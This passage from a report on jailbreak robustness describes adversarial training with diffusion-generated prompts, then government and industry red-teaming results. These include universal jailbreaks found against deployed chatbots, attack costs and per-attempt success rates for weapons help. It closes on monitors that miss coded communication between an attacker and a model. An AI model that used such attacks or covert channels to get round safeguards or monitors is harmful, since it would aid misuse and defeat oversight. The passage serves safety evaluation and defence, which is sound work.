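The perturbation δ changes the vectors that represent the tokens, not the tokens themselves. Each attack step adjusts δ to make the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely. Training then adjusts the parameters θ to do the opposite. Hu and colleagues limit the number of attack steps but not the size of δ. Another term in the loss keeps the model's answers to ordinary prompts close to the original model's answers.

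They tested the models with five attacks on 100 harmful behaviours from another collection. One generated prompts with the diffusion method. The other four included gradient search, many random changes to the prompt, and rewriting by another language model. The results below are for a Llama 3 chatbot with 8 billion parameters that had already received ordinary safety training.

| Further training | Success of diffusion attack | Highest success among the other four | At least one attack succeeds | Helpfulness score |
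|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 99% | 100% | 0.660 |
| Adversarial training on the fixed list | 88% | 13% | 88% | 0.464 |
| MixAT, which also searches for token strings | 77% | 4% | 77% | 0.456 |
| Generated prompts without perturbations | 23% | 88% | 88% | 0.536 |
| Generated prompts with perturbations | 32% | 8% | 36% | 0.464 |

Adversarial training on the fixed list left the model vulnerable to prompts from the diffusion model, and training on generated prompts without perturbations left it vulnerable to random alterations. Combining generated prompts with perturbations reduced the share of behaviours on which any attack worked to 36%. For a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, it was 18%, compared with 75% for the best earlier method tested.

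The lead over earlier methods comes almost entirely from the diffusion attack, which generates prompts by the same method used to create the new training set. MixAT did slightly better than the new method against the strongest of the other four attacks. The main tests also omit translation and past-tense rewording, the two failures that Hu and colleagues use to introduce the problem. However, diffusion prompts made for one model worked on other models much more often than gradient-search prompts did, which suggests that diffusion prompts expose weaknesses many chatbots share.

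Hu and colleagues also compared the effect of more prompts with the effect of better ones. The diffusion attack succeeded 54% of the time after training with one generated prompt per behaviour, and 22% of the time with 16. When they used the 16 least effective of the 1,000 candidates instead of the 16 most effective, the attack succeeded 61% of the time. Training with one effective prompt per behaviour therefore protected the model better than training with 16 ineffective ones. Most of the ineffective prompts had failed to draw out the harmful answer even before the new training, so the model had little to learn from them.

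Their theorem gives a reason to expect better coverage to help. If the absolute value of the robust loss never exceeds $M$, and the generated prompts differ from real ones by an average of at most ε in total variation distance, then the average robust loss on the two differs by at most $2M\varepsilon$. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The guarantee is strong only if the diffusion model's prompts are very similar in distribution to those attackers write, which is hard to establish for text.

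The extra robustness also reduced helpfulness. The helpfulness score in the table, measured on harmless questions that look harmful, fell from 0.660 to 0.464 for Llama, about as much as with the other adversarial methods, and from 0.748 to 0.464 for Qwen. WildJailbreak avoided most of this problem by including harmless prompts in the attackers' style, though the two studies used different models and tests.

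### How hard deployed systems are to jailbreak

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests commercial AI systems by trying to break their safeguards. According to its 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, testers found a universal jailbreak (one that works across a range of harmful requests) for every system they attacked.

An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack on one system's safeguards against biological misuse. For another system, released six months later, an expert had to invent a new attack, which took more than seven hours, or about 40 times as much effort.

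AISI found little sign that more capable models are better protected. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public contest. A linear fit on GPQA scores explained less than a tenth of the variation in resistance ($R^2 = 0.097$). The attacks apparently came from a contest that Gray Swan (2025), a security company, ran with AISI to test AI agents. Participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times.

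In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on this work, AISI researcher Xander Davies describes the relationship as positive but weak, and attributes the larger improvements to companies' deliberate investment in safeguards. His best evidence is a single model on which his team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Pretraining and general ability were the same in both cases, so the developers had evidently put more work into blocking biological misuse. AISI notes, however, that requests with few legitimate uses may also be easier to block.

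More recent tests of four leading models show similar differences between companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, split known jailbreaks into their basic parts, recombined them automatically, and estimated how much an attacker using this method would spend to find a universal jailbreak. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

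FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak would cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000, at least 240 times the figure for Grok. These estimates assume an attacker who makes little effort to adapt. For some models, an expert who learned from earlier attempts could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

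FAR.AI adds that every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack for which other companies already had defences. The weaker models therefore failed even though people in the field knew what to defend against.

For models released in November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons.

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
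|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

In a public contest Gray Swan held from November 16 to 27, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% across 24 models. Even a low rate can matter because an attacker may try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 230 attempts at 0.3%, and after six at 11.4%. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failures and companies can block their accounts. A single success is much less useful to an attacker than a universal jailbreak.

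These tests measure whole systems, so they cannot show how much of the protection comes from what a model learned. Companies also filter prompts and answers, and some use separate models to monitor conversations. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on a test of biological safeguards change from one day to the next, which SecureBio takes as evidence that companies are adjusting these filters and monitors. Someone comparing scores could therefore mistake a change in the filters for a change in the model.

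Safety classifiers can also skew comparisons of how well closed and open models have learned to refuse. For its safety index, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) tests closed models through their companies' own services but runs models with downloadable weights without safety classifiers. This realistically reflects what an attacker faces, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the classifiers out. But a closed model could score higher than an open one even if both had learned to refuse equally well.

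Filters can also have gaps in coverage. AISI warns that an attacker and a capable model may communicate in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't decode. Wei and colleagues had already argued in 2023 that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.
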